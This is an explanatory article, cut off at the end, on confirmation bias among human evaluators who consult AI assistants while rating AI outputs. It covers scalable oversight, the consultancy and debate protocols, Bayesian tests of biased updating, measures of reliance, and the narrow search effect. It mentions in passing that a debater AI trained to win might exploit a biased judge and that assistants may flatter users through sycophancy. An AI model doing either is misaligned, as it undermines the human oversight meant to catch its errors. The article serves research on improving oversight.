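# Confirmation bias in human overseers who consult AI tools while judging AI outputs

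## How people judge AI outputs with the help of AI tools

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It can affect evaluators (also called overseers), the people who judge the outputs of an AI system (the overseen model). Evaluators increasingly consult an AI tool (the assistant) as they work, which may be a different system or the overseen model itself. An evaluator who already leans towards a verdict can question the assistant, interpret its replies and decide when to stop asking in ways that preserve that verdict, whether or not it is right.

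Developers use human judgments to train, evaluate, monitor and red-team AI models. Training is the best-known use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they preferred. A mistaken rating there affects more than the answer being rated, since training pushes the model towards whatever the evaluator was wrong to like. Developers also use human judgments to measure how often a model errs and to monitor models in use. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave and then judging whether it did. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Having an AI do the rating mostly moves the human judgment to other steps. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI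 Complementarity* that people still supply the judgments used to train and check AI raters, and that developers who train a model against written rules need people to write them.

AI outputs are getting harder to judge. Shi and colleagues report that outputs grow longer and more complex with each model generation, and that evaluators under time pressure may reward answers that only look good over better ones. For agents, which are AI systems that carry out long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats it as impossible for people to approve every action and includes AI-assisted oversight among the ways to cope.

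Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with AI help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes two meanings the term has had. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also mean only reviewing more items. *Comprehension Audits* reports that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

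The simplest arrangement is rater assistance, in which the evaluator gets an AI tool that looks for flaws in the output or does part of the checking. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes two ways this can go wrong, over-reliance (following the assistant when it is wrong) and under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right). Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, worry that a rater "spoon-fed" with an answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer, in which case the human adds nothing.

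### One assisted judgment, step by step

In a fact-checking task that Jain and colleagues built, for example, the rater sees a user's prompt, the response from Google's Gemini model, and one target sentence from that response. The rater marks the sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed", or as needing no check. A sentence counts as accurate only if every factual claim in it is accurate. An AI assistant, also a Gemini model, splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and then gives its own rating.

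One of the study's sample reports is about vitamin C in strawberries. Suppose the target sentence is "Strawberries provide a significant share of the vitamin C an adult needs each day", and that the evaluator can also type questions to the assistant, which evaluators in the study could not do.

1. The evaluator reads the sentence. It arrives in fluent, confident prose from a model she knows to be right most of the time, which is already some reason to lean one way.

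2. She forms a first verdict, the answer she leans towards before she consults the assistant or checks sources. Perhaps she remembers from school that berries are full of vitamin C. Perhaps she has no idea and simply goes along with the sentence. Either way she now has something to confirm.

3. She asks a question. "Why are strawberries such a good source of vitamin C?" presupposes the answer, which makes it a directionally narrow query. "How much vitamin C do 100 grams of strawberries contain, and how much does an adult need?" leaves it open. The slant can also enter without her: in the sample report, the assistant's own first search was "strawberries good source of vitamin C".

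4. She reads the reply. The sample report quotes a health page that puts an adult's need at 40 mg a day, a US Department of Agriculture entry of 58.8 mg per 100 grams, and an article that calls the content highly variable, generally 5 to 50 mg. The assistant's summary uses the 58.8 and leaves out the range. By that figure 100 grams covers the day's need almost one and a half times over; at the bottom of the range it covers an eighth. An evaluator who leans towards "Accurate" can take 58.8 as the fact and the range as a quibble, while one who leans the other way can seize on "highly variable". The reply may carry a slant of its own, too, if the assistant is prone to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has shown.

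5. She decides to stop. No rule tells her when she has checked enough, so she can quit after a reply that agrees with her and carry on after one that does not. This habit does harm even when every question is fair. Imagine replies so worthless that they agree with her half the time by chance. If she stops at the first agreement and allows herself three tries, she ends on agreement seven times out of eight.

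6. She gives a final rating, and often a confidence level with it. By now she is working partly from memory, and the evidence that fitted her verdict may be easier to recall. "Completely confident" looks the same on the form whether her search was balanced or one-sided.

The overseer will probably rate the sentence about strawberries correctly even if she handles the evidence badly, because the sentence is broadly true. Bias is a fault in how someone handles evidence, so a single correct or incorrect rating is little help in detecting it. Distinguishing bias from sensible updating takes a formal test.

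### Confirmation bias, automation bias and motivated search

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a standard review in psychology, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand". Later definitions, such as FORRT's glossary entry *Confirmation bias*, add recall. In the strawberry case, search covers the wording of the question and the decision to stop, interpretation covers what the evaluator makes of the 5-to-50 range, and recall covers what she remembers when she fills in the form. Because Nickerson's definition includes a "hypothesis in hand", she can be biased towards the sentence about strawberries without believing it, just because she is testing that sentence and not its opposite.

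Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or missing what the machine missed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates errors of commission from errors of omission. The evaluator makes an error of commission if she marks a false sentence "Accurate" because the report reads "Accurate, confidence high (95%)". She makes an error of omission if the assistant overlooks a claim in a sentence and she does not think to check it because she sees no verdict on it. Jain and colleagues warned their raters about this possibility. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not mention confirmation bias.

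Automation bias and confirmation bias have different effects when the assistant disagrees with the evaluator. Suppose she leans towards "Accurate" and the assistant's report concludes "Inaccurate". Automation bias would lead her to change her rating without checking, whereas confirmation bias would lead her to find fault with the report. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* draws much the same distinction for doctors: confirmation bias leads them to overweight evidence for the diagnosis they already presumed, and automation bias leads them to accept the system's guidance and stop looking. When the assistant agrees with the evaluator's first verdict, both biases produce the same rating after the same short search, so an observer couldn't tell which was at work.

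Motivated search differs from ordinary confirmation bias in that the person wants a particular conclusion and looks for evidence, or stops looking, in order to reach it. Suppose our evaluator marked a near-identical strawberry sentence "Accurate" ten minutes ago and would rather not have been wrong. She may half suspect that the claim is overstated and still keep searching until something supports it. A red-teamer who would like to report a successful attack has a similar motive to find that the model misbehaved. The behavioural economics glossary entry *Confirmation bias* contrasts a shopper who seeks out good reviews of a favourite brand with people who, without any motive, lean on whatever information they met first. Paid raters checking facts about fruit have little reason to want either answer, so unmotivated bias is probably more common in routine rating work.

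Automation bias can also turn into confirmation bias within a single judgment. Suppose an evaluator with no opinion about strawberries reads the assistant's "Accurate" and adopts it, which is automation bias. The verdict is now her hypothesis, and when she opens the quotations to check it, she notes the 58.8, skims past the range, and becomes more confident. That check is confirmation bias, though to an observer it looks like diligence. Confirmation bias can also lead to automation bias. An evaluator with a firm view asks a slanted question, gets the agreement she invited, concludes that the assistant is reliable, and accepts its next ten reports unread. Some definitions blur the distinction between the two biases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes automation bias as over-trusting a system's suggestions, accepting outputs that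 agree and discounting evidence that contradicts them, which is very nearly a description of confirmation bias.

### Where the first verdict comes from

An evaluator's first verdict can come from their own opinion or from the answer of the model they are overseeing. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scalable oversight, describes the ideal judge as someone with neutral priors who does not know which answer the untrusted model favours. Real evaluators often already have opinions, and they frequently see the model's output before or while they judge it. Even without seeing the output, they may guess what it will be, or assume that a model so competent at other tasks must also be competent at this one.

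In fact-checking, evaluators can hardly avoid seeing the model's answer, because it is the sentence they are judging. An evaluator's initial opinion may be independent of the model, if she remembers the berries from school, or may depend on it, if she leans towards "Accurate" because Gemini wrote the sentence. The screen layout can further blur this distinction. Jain and colleagues displayed the assistant's report above the sentence and the rating scale, so raters reading from the top would see the assistant's conclusions, in the versions that showed them, before they had a chance to form a view.

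Confirmation bias can lead an evaluator to defend either her own opinion or the model's answer, and the resulting mistakes differ. If she defends her own opinion, she may reject a true sentence or accept a false one that she believes, but her errors aren't necessarily related to the model's. Other evaluators will hold other opinions, so some of the errors may cancel when a developer pools their ratings. If she defends the model's answer, she lets through the model's errors, which she is there to catch. Everyone who saw that answer is biased in the same direction, so pooling helps less.

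If a capable model is usually right, its answer is evidence, and an evaluator can reasonably lean towards it. But she counts that evidence twice if she leans towards "Accurate" because the model wrote the sentence, reads ambiguous quotations in that light, and then treats the quotations as independent support for the model. She can make the same mistake again when she consults an assistant that is the overseen model itself, or a closely related model with the same gaps in its knowledge, and treats its agreement as independent.

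### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

Consultancy is one of a few standard protocols for studying assisted judgment. One AI argues to the evaluator for a single answer, usually one the experimenter assigned, and the evaluator can question it before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, on average.

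In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chose. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) describes a version in which developers also train the AI to be as convincing as possible. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker form without that training.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the evaluator decides between them. Its proponents hope the correct answer has the advantage, since each AI can point out what the other has hidden or got wrong.

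*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. Ordinary use is closer to open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer, than to the form in which the answer is assigned. An evaluator who always defers does no better than chance when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, whereas deferring to a strong model that chooses its own answer usually leads to the right one. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that experiments with assigned answers cannot directly test the concern that a model's good record alone might bias its judges.

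Debate presents the evaluator with opposing arguments, but this helps only if she considers them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) names human bias as an open question for debate. A biased judge could still reach sound verdicts if she adjusts when a debater exposes her bias. But a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and reject the arguments showing why it is misleading, and the best strategy for an AI trained to win would then be to exploit her. Irving and Askell's intuition was that debate improves on judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the failings of those below it, but they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. They proposed to find out through experiments with human debaters in place of AIs, and were somewhat reassured that developers can select and train their judges. In 2026, Recchia and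 colleagues still found little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight.

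## How to tell confirmation bias from reasonable updating

An evaluator who checks an answer from a model that is usually right and finds nothing wrong can reasonably become more confident in the answer, even though this looks like confirmation bias. If the check could have found an error and didn't, that is some evidence that there was no error. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the check was to catch an error if there was one.

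### Bayes' rule and log odds

The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, or p/(1−p). A probability of 75% gives odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the answer is right) / P(evidence if the answer is wrong)

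The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If an evaluator would be equally likely to find a certain web page whether the answer was right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the page should not change her confidence, however well it seems to fit.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%, and they are negative below 50%. On this scale, a piece of independent evidence adds or subtracts the same amount wherever the evaluator started, so researchers can compare people who began with different opinions. Log odds are infinite at 100% and negative infinite at 0%, so Recchia and colleagues, who measured their evaluators on this scale, counted anything above 99% as 99% and anything below 1% as 1%.

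### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and the evaluator knows it. A good search turns up a contradiction for 40% of the model's wrong answers. It also turns up a spurious contradiction for 5% of the right ones, perhaps because some web page is out of date. So the search finds nothing for 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Finding nothing therefore raises the odds that the answer is right from 3 to 4.75, and the probability from 75% to about 83%. An evaluator whose confidence rises by that much is updating reasonably.

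Now suppose her queries are confirmatory. She asks why strawberries are such a good source of vitamin C, and she gets reasons. Such searches expose only 10% of wrong answers and still raise false alarms on 5% of correct ones. Finding no problem now has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, which raises her confidence that the answer is correct from 75% to only about 76%.

The two searches can feel identical because both end with no problem found. The evaluator's error would be to treat an uninformative search as informative and raise her confidence in the answer to 83% when the evidence supported only 76%. For every hundred answers she passed, she would expect 17 to be wrong, but 24 would be. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people ignore weak evidence, so the remaining evidence can mostly favor one theory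 whichever theory is true. People who understand this filtering are not misled by it, while less sophisticated people end up with biased beliefs. Similarly, an evaluator who asks a leading question but gives the answer almost no weight wastes some time without misleading herself.

### A test that uses the wrong answers

Nobody can tell from one uneventful search whether an evaluator has become too confident. An experimenter who knows which answers are wrong can judge this better by averaging over those answers.

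Take the good search again. When the model's answer is wrong, the search finds nothing 60% of the time, and the evaluator's log odds for the answer should rise by ln(0.95/0.60), or 0.46. The other 40% of the time it finds a contradiction, and her log odds should change by ln(0.05/0.40), or −2.08. The average change is

0.60 × 0.46 − 0.40 × 2.08 = −0.56.

When the model's answers are wrong, a well-calibrated evaluator's log odds for them should fall on average, even though she rightly becomes more confident in most of them. Contradictions are less common than confirmations, but each one shifts her log odds much more.

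This does not depend on the particular numbers. For any check, the average change over wrong answers is

Σ P(result if wrong) × ln [P(result if right) / P(result if wrong)],

summed over the possible results. That is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the divergence is never negative. It is zero only if every result is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, in which case the check was worthless. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the matching result for the probability a person gives to the truth, and trace the idea through the statistician I. J. Good to Alan Turing. They illustrate it with Alice, who gives a 10% chance that a die is loaded to favour the five. If it is loaded, a single throw will still come up something else 80% of the time, and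 she will become slightly more confident that the die is fair. But the occasional five moves her further the other way, and on average her probability that it is loaded goes up, from 0.1 to 0.10064.

The formula does not include the evaluator's starting odds, so the test works even on someone who initially trusted the model far too much, as long as she weighs the new evidence properly. Francetich and Kreps also derive a limit on how likely honest updating is to mislead someone, whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop. If an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that the answer is wrong, and it is wrong, the chance that her estimate ends up below 1% is at most about 30%. Stopping at the first reply that agrees with her therefore does not justify becoming more confident in wrong answers on average. A careful evaluator who stops there still counts the earlier replies that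 disagreed.

By contrast, an evaluator who makes confirmatory searches but updates as if they were good ones becomes more confident in the model's errors. Her average change over the wrong answers is 0.90 × 0.46 − 0.10 × 2.08, or about +0.21. If she had allowed for the weakness of her searches, her confidence in those answers would have fallen by an average of 0.02.

The test can mislead when it includes few wrong answers. With only three, there is a 22% chance that a good search finds nothing on any of them, in which case even a faultless evaluator's average goes up. With twenty, the chance of a rise is under 2%, but if the model is right 75% of the time, the experimenter needs about eighty answers to get twenty wrong ones.

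Adding evaluators is a poor substitute for adding answers, because evaluators share sources. If the model picked up a false claim from a popular website, everyone who checks the claim may find the same website and reasonably become more confident. A hundred people judging the same twelve wrong answers produce 1,200 changes in log odds, but if they all read the same pages, the data contain only twelve independent samples of evidence.

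An evaluator may also simply have been mistaken about how good the search was. If her employer told her that the tool catches 40% of errors when it catches 10%, her average will rise by the same 0.21 even if she is impartial. A rise therefore shows that evaluators trusted their checks too much, but finding out why takes other evidence, such as the wording of their queries.

An evaluator whose average falls may still be biased. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, model selective perception by shrinking unwelcome evidence to a fraction of its true size. If an evaluator did this to the log odds here, giving every contradiction half its weight, her average would still fall, by 0.14. The test would detect her bias only if she cut the weight to about a third.

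### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Calculating log odds requires evaluators to state probabilities. But most studies of people working with AI record only the final decision and measure whether people followed the AI when they should have.

To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, a researcher needs to know what the evaluator would have decided without the assistant. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies her response to the advice by whether her first decision and the advice were right. When her first decision was right and the advice wrong, switching is over-reliance and staying is correct self-reliance. When her first decision was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct AI reliance and staying is under-reliance, which the paper calls incorrect self-reliance. The over-reliance rate is the share of cases of the first kind in which she switched, and the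 under-reliance rate is the share of cases of the second kind in which she stayed.

Researchers get this unassisted baseline in different ways. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate. This gives each person's unassisted verdict on each image. Jain and colleagues had 475 raters check facts without the assistant, and 75.1% of their ratings were right, against 87.7% for the AI alone. A group baseline like that shows whether assistance helps on average, but not what a particular assisted rater would have thought about a particular sentence without assistance.

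Overall accuracy can hide both kinds of error. Suppose an assistant is right about 75 of 100 sentences, and two evaluators would each be right about the same 55 if they worked alone. One evaluator always follows the assistant, while the other decides case by case whether to follow it.

| First verdict | Assistant | Sentences | Right at the end: always follows | Right at the end: picks and chooses |
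|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Both evaluators score 75%. The follower has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero, so a developer could replace her with the assistant and lose nothing. The other evaluator has an over-reliance rate of 20% and an under-reliance rate of 27%. She corrects the assistant on eight sentences and wrongly overrules it on eight others. If the purpose is to catch AI errors, she is much more useful than the follower.

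Neither rate includes the last row of cases, where the evaluator and the assistant make the same mistake. When they agree from the start, her final answer can't show whether she relied on the assistant. This omission matters for studying confirmation bias, because these are the cases where the assistant supports a mistaken first verdict. Some researchers define over-reliance more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, defines it as accepting incorrect advice, without mentioning a first decision. By that definition, the second evaluator's over-reliance rate is 17 out of 25, or 68%, for the same behaviour. Rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the definitions match.

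Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise the more basic objection that these rates depend on hindsight. In the table, evaluator and assistant disagree about 40 sentences, and the assistant is right about 30 of them. If nothing in the evidence showed which 30, always following the assistant would be the best policy, yet an evaluator who did so would have an over-reliance rate of 100% by the usual count. Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer, and compare that with the level a rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. They split the shortfall in performance into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong occasions.

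Suppose the evidence was good enough to settle all 40 disagreements. A perfect evaluator would get 40 right, and blindly following the assistant gets 30. Both of our evaluators got 30, so each fell 10 short of perfect. The follower's shortfall is entirely reliance loss. The other evaluator followed the assistant 24 times, and someone who followed it 24 times on the best occasions would have got 34 right. So 6 of her 10 errors come from following it too seldom and 4 from choosing the wrong occasions. She might need both information about the assistant's accuracy and help reading the evidence, and the simple rates do not separate those two needs.

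None of these figures measures confirmation bias. An evaluator who clings to her first verdict will have a high under-reliance rate, but so will one who has good reason to distrust the tool.

### Is favouring what fits a bias at all?

Bayes' rule requires people to take account of what they already believe, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much of what people call confirmation bias is a mistake.

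The classic case for calling it a bias to scrutinise unwelcome evidence more harshly comes from *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed research on whether it deters murder. They tended to accept the studies that supported their view at face value and criticise the others, and each side reported becoming surer of its original view. In two experiments on how this happens, reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and worked harder to refute them, and so judged them weaker.

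Gerber and Green reply that doubting unwelcome evidence is often what Bayes' rule requires. They imagine a manager who hears from a dozen co-workers that an employee is doing a bad job, and then from one more that he is very capable. The last report is no less reliable than the others, but it is probably wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) similarly points out that you would believe a friend in Berkeley who said she saw a coyote outside her house, but not if she said it was a polar bear.

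This is a good reason to doubt contrary evidence, but not to grow more convinced of the original view after seeing it. Suppose each co-worker is right 70% of the time, independently of the rest, and the manager started at even odds. After twelve bad reports, the odds that the employee is bad are about 26,000 to 1. The good report lowers them to about 11,000 to 1. The manager is still practically certain that the employee is bad, and is right to think the good report mistaken, but is less certain than before. Gerber and Green accept that moving away from contrary evidence is generally inconsistent with Bayes' rule, but they doubt that it happens often. Lord and colleagues found polarization by asking people how their views had changed, and it mostly disappeared when later researchers measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a follow-up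 in *Psychological Science*, also found that polarization does occur, but infrequently.

In theory, people who update reasonably can also polarize. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) cites a proof that Bayesians can't polarize over a single question whose possible answers lie along one line, but shows that some kinds of polarization become possible when several questions are involved. Fact-checking often involves several questions. For example, two evaluators who disagree about whether a website is honest can read the same page and reasonably move apart on whether the sentence they are checking is true.

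Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, goes further and argues that people can rationally expect their opinions to drift in a particular direction if the evidence is ambiguous enough that the right response to it isn't obvious. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the orthodox view that people should not expect their opinions to drift either way on average. In the example of the good search, about 86% of searches find nothing and leave the evaluator at 83%, and about 14% find a contradiction and leave the evaluator at 27%. The average is 75%, where the evaluator began. On the orthodox view, an evaluator who expects to finish above 75% on average should already be above it. If Dorst is right, such a drift would not by itself prove that an evaluator facing ambiguous sources had reasoned badly.

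The hardest case is selective scrutiny, where people examine unwelcome evidence more closely. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, separates this from dogmatism, which is dismissing all evidence against one's belief as misleading. He thinks dogmatism is clearly unreasonable, because a dogmatist faced with two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other would end up believing whichever she happened to consult first. But people in the experiments tend to pay more attention to contrary evidence, and Kelly points out that closer attention is a good way to find real flaws. In the model of *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), even a perfectly rational person gives contradictory information extra scrutiny when scrutiny takes neither very little nor very much effort.

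I think Kelly's defence holds for each flaw that an evaluator finds, but it doesn't justify her overall verdict. Suppose she scrutinises every source that contradicts the model but accepts all the supporting ones unchecked. Her criticisms may all be correct. But she never looked for flaws in the supporting sources, so not knowing of any is again no evidence that those sources are sound, and she has to give them less weight.

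The same condition applies to a recent and more radical defence. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) uses quantum probability to model someone choosing between sources of information with different slants. When two hypotheses seem equally likely, a neutral source minimises the chance of error. As the person comes to favour one hypothesis, the best source leans more towards it. On this account, seeking out sources that favour one's existing view can be optimal. But the decision-maker in the model knows exactly how slanted each source is and takes that into account when updating. An evaluator who types a leading question into a chat window doesn't have that information.

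## How a first verdict shapes what evaluators ask the tool

An evaluator can ask slanted questions without wanting any particular answer, because people tend to test an idea by looking at cases that ought to fit it. Research has shown that this habit is often efficient, although psychologists long treated it as a mistake.

### Positive testing

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. People who made the typical guess, "increasing by 2", tried triples like 6, 8, 10, heard "yes" each time, and often became confident. But the rule was "increasing numbers". Every triple that goes up by 2 also fits that rule, so they could have continued forever without hearing a "no". To find their mistake, they had to try a triple they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7.

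Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit positive testing, and argue that it failed here because Wason chose a rule broader than the guesses people were likely to make. Had the rule been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "increasing by 2" would have been too broad, and only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have shown that it was wrong. A good tester looks for the cases most likely to prove her wrong, which are often cases she expects to fit.

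Suppose a share p of all cases have some property, and the tester's rule picks out about the same number of cases. The rule then wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If p is below a half, the wrongly included cases are easier to find, because they sit in a smaller group:

chance that a positive test exposes an error / chance that a negative test does = (1 − p)/p.

For a property that 10% of cases have, positive tests are nine times as likely to expose an error.

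Suppose 25 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and an evaluator suspects 25 answers, of which 15 are wrong. If she checks an answer she suspects, she has a 40% chance of finding that her hunch was mistaken. If she checks one she doesn't suspect, the chance is 13%. Checking the answers she suspects, known as positive testing, is therefore three times as likely to reveal a mistake in her hunch, but the mistakes it reveals are all false alarms. It can't reveal the ten wrong answers she didn't suspect, which are the ones an overseer is there to find. Klayman and Ha make the same point about serious infectious diseases, where a missed case matters more than a false alarm, so the people to re-examine are those who tested negative. Likewise, a developer for whom missed errors matter more than false alarms should re-check a sample of the outputs that evaluators passed.

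A question can also fail because it would get the same answer whatever the truth. In experiments by Snyder and Swann (1978), people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert, and often chose to ask "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" An introvert can answer that as easily as an extrovert. "Are you shy?" is a positive test for introversion, but it is still informative because an extrovert will say no. Klayman and Ha report that people tend to pick informative questions when they can, though still ones to which "yes" would support their hypothesis.

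"Are strawberries a good source of vitamin C?" is a useful positive test because the answer could be no, while "Why are strawberries such a good source of vitamin C?" assumes that they are. Wording also matters more to an evaluator than it did to Wason's participants, because Wason answered truthfully whatever they proposed, whereas a search engine or chatbot selects material to match the query.

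### The narrow search effect

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) propose that people's beliefs slant their search terms, and that tools built to return the most relevant results then give them slanted facts. They tested this in 21 studies, 14 of which were preregistered, with 9,906 participants in total. The participants were researching topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, not judging AI outputs.

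To test the first step, they asked 768 people for their beliefs and then for a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated the direction of each term's slant, if any. Beliefs and wording were correlated on all six topics, but weakly. At the highest correlation, 0.24, beliefs accounted for about 6% of the variation in wording. Most terms were neutral, and the share with any slant ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus.

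The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding them lowered the correlation only to 0.31.

For the second step, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The random assignment means the two groups should have started with similar beliefs on average. After the search, their beliefs differed in the direction of the phrases on every topic. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations.

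| Topic | Correlation of belief and wording | Opposite Google queries (d) | Opposite ChatGPT queries (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 0.13 | 1.08 | see below |
| Gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

In the ChatGPT study, 774 people read a reply from GPT-3.5 to one of the two opposite queries. Their beliefs shifted in the direction of the query even though the replies acknowledged the other side. For instance, the reply on caffeine's benefits also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The paper gives the caffeine effect as 0.1, which must be a misprint, because a difference that small could not reach the reported significance level with about 190 people per topic. Another study, in which 674 people saw Google results about either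 the benefits or the risks of a food they had chosen, has a similar problem. The printed d is 1.97, but the test statistic implies about 0.35.

When Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same balanced results under three different search terms, people's beliefs did not differ by search term. Search results could also affect behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those assigned to look up caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those assigned to look up its risks.

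These effects are large partly because the experiments gave everyone a slanted query, which most people do not write for themselves. In a study of 751 people that better reflects ordinary use, half searched with their own terms and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among those who used their own terms, and 0.55 among those given the broad query. The wording of the query accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. People would have held most of their later beliefs anyway, and some of that is reasonable, since one search need not outweigh everything a person already knows about caffeine.

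### Prompting people and broadening the results

Searching a second time did not weaken the link between people's initial and final beliefs about caffeine. Leung and Urminsky had half of 130 people search twice, and the correlation between initial and final beliefs was 0.73 in that half and 0.58 among those who searched once. A second query worded like the first mostly returns similar information.

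In a study of 431 people, those who searched for caffeine's benefits ended up 1.67 points more favourable towards it, on a seven-point scale, than those who searched for its risks. When the experimenters first asked people to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, the gap fell by about half, to 0.87 points.

The other remedy was to change what the tool returned. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots on ChatGPT and had 793 people ask one of them how age affects mental ability. One was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, the other to give a balanced view with several perspectives, both in 250 words. People who used the balanced chatbot became more positive about the effect of age on mental ability (3.98 against 3.40, a d of about 0.39). A search engine that mixed favourable and unfavourable results had a similar effect among 770 people (3.88 against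 3.28, a d of about 0.42). A smaller study of caffeine, with 193 people, alternated results for the person's own search term with results for a broad one (a d of about 0.31). Users in all three studies found the broader material as useful and relevant as the narrow material.

None of these studies compared people's conclusions with known correct answers, so they show that broader results changed people's minds but not that people ended up closer to the truth. A developer would want to know whether they did before giving such a tool to evaluators. Leung and Urminsky expect broadening to be of little use for a specific fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, and many of the claims that evaluators check are of this kind. They also expect broadening to expose some people to more misinformation where misinformation is common.

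A tool that rewrites users' queries to broaden them also has to do so every time. Microsoft's Bing, then running on GPT-4, changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching, but it did not do this for every query, and Leung and Urminsky still found the narrow search effect when people used it to look up caffeine.

An assistant could instead ask the evaluator what she wants to find out, but this may make her review its answers less carefully. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant that either did or did not ask clarifying questions first. The questions made people feel better understood, but they then spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

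### Copying the claim into the query

An evaluator who is checking a sentence can simply paste it into the tool as a query. Research on false news, in which the experimenters knew the correct answers, suggests that this is risky.

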